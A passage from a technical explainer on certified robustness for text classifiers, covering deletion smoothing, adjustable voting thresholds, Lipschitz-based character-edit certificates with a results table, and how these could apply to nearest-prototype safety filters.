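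In tests on reviews, spam and unreliable news, this approach raised the average certified number of edits by more than 50% over earlier methods, and the median number of edited texts covered by a guarantee by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A few extra edits are enough to produce an increase that large, because a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about ten million single replacements. Accuracy on unedited texts was up to two points lower than with the earlier smoothed classifiers. Smoothing itself may reduce accuracy by more than that, since the earlier classifiers also worked with some of the text missing.

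Certification takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 shortened copies of each text to choose its label and 4,000 to certify it, so 10,000 texts would need 50 million passes through the model. Each pass takes less computation than a pass on the full text.

### Reading a certificate correctly

A certificate for one edit can be too strong, as the example of "now open" and "not open" showed. For a safety filter, a certificate for one word means that adding or removing "not" cannot change the label. This is reasonable for a long text with many signs of harm, but not for a short instruction whose meaning depends on that word.

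The number of typos a certificate covers also depends on the unit the classifier deletes. If it deletes tokens, the certificate counts changed tokens, and Tao and colleagues found that replacing one character typically changes about three tokens. A certificate for five token edits may therefore cover only one typo. If the classifier deletes whole words instead, each misspelled word can count as one edit.

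Huang and colleagues (2023) allow the voting threshold to differ from one half, so a safety filter can also protect one class more than the other. Suppose the filter flags a text as unsafe when at least 20% of its shortened copies look unsafe. At p = 0.9, an unsafe text with 95% of the votes for its label would keep that label under any 13 edits, compared with five under a simple majority. But a safe text with 95% of the votes for its label would be certified for only one edit, and the filter would refuse more safe texts. In the malware test, a similar change raised the median guarantee for malicious files from 137 bytes to as much as 582 without lowering accuracy.

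### Certificates for character edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtain a guarantee from a single pass through the classifier, with no voting. They calculate a limit on how much inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change the difference between two class scores. Dividing the current difference by this limit and rounding down gives the certified number of edits. The method applies the Lipschitz theorem from earlier, with the number of changed characters as the distance between texts.

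They find the limit by calculating how much each layer can stretch a difference and multiplying the results. During training, they also divide each layer's output by that layer's limit, which keeps the product at or below one. For each dataset, the table gives percentages for the version that certified the most texts against one edit. The third column comes from trying every possible single edit, as many as 85,686 for one news article.

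| Dataset | Accuracy | Withstood every single edit | Certified for one edit | Certified for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2, short film comments | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 5.90 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 75.33 |

Certifying an AG News article took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit. But except on Fake-News, the method failed to certify many texts whose classification no single edit could change. The Fake-News result comes from only 50 articles, and longer texts were generally easier to certify.

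The limits on each layer also reduced the networks' accuracy on a validation set from SST-2, from 86–89% with ordinary training to 63–67%. Always choosing the more common label would have scored about 56%.

These are small convolutional networks, which process short runs of characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that their proof doesn't cover transformers, the type of network behind most current text encoders. Changing one character can make a tokenizer split a word differently, and a standard transformer has no overall limit on how much it can amplify a difference between inputs.

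### Using a guarantee with prototypes

None of these papers reports a test on a nearest-prototype text classifier. The experiments used a malware detector, small convolutional networks and language models with ordinary classification layers.

Deletion smoothing should work with prototypes, because the proof uses only the labels of the shortened copies and applies to any classifier. The program would embed each copy and count the label of its nearest prototype as one vote. The main uncertainty is accuracy, since an encoder trained on complete sentences may embed fragments poorly. Computing the prototypes from shortened examples too might help.

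Running the vote only on texts near the boundary would save computing time but break the guarantee. An attacker could move a text all the way across the band around the boundary, to where the ordinary classifier would label it without a vote. A certificate has to cover every step that decides the label, including the choice of which classifier to use.

The character certificate would also work for a classifier with one Euclidean prototype per class. Such a classifier's class scores are linear, like those of the last layer in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' networks, so class means could replace that layer. The encoder would still have to be one of their small networks, which lack the extensive pretraining that lets a prototype classifier learn from a few examples.
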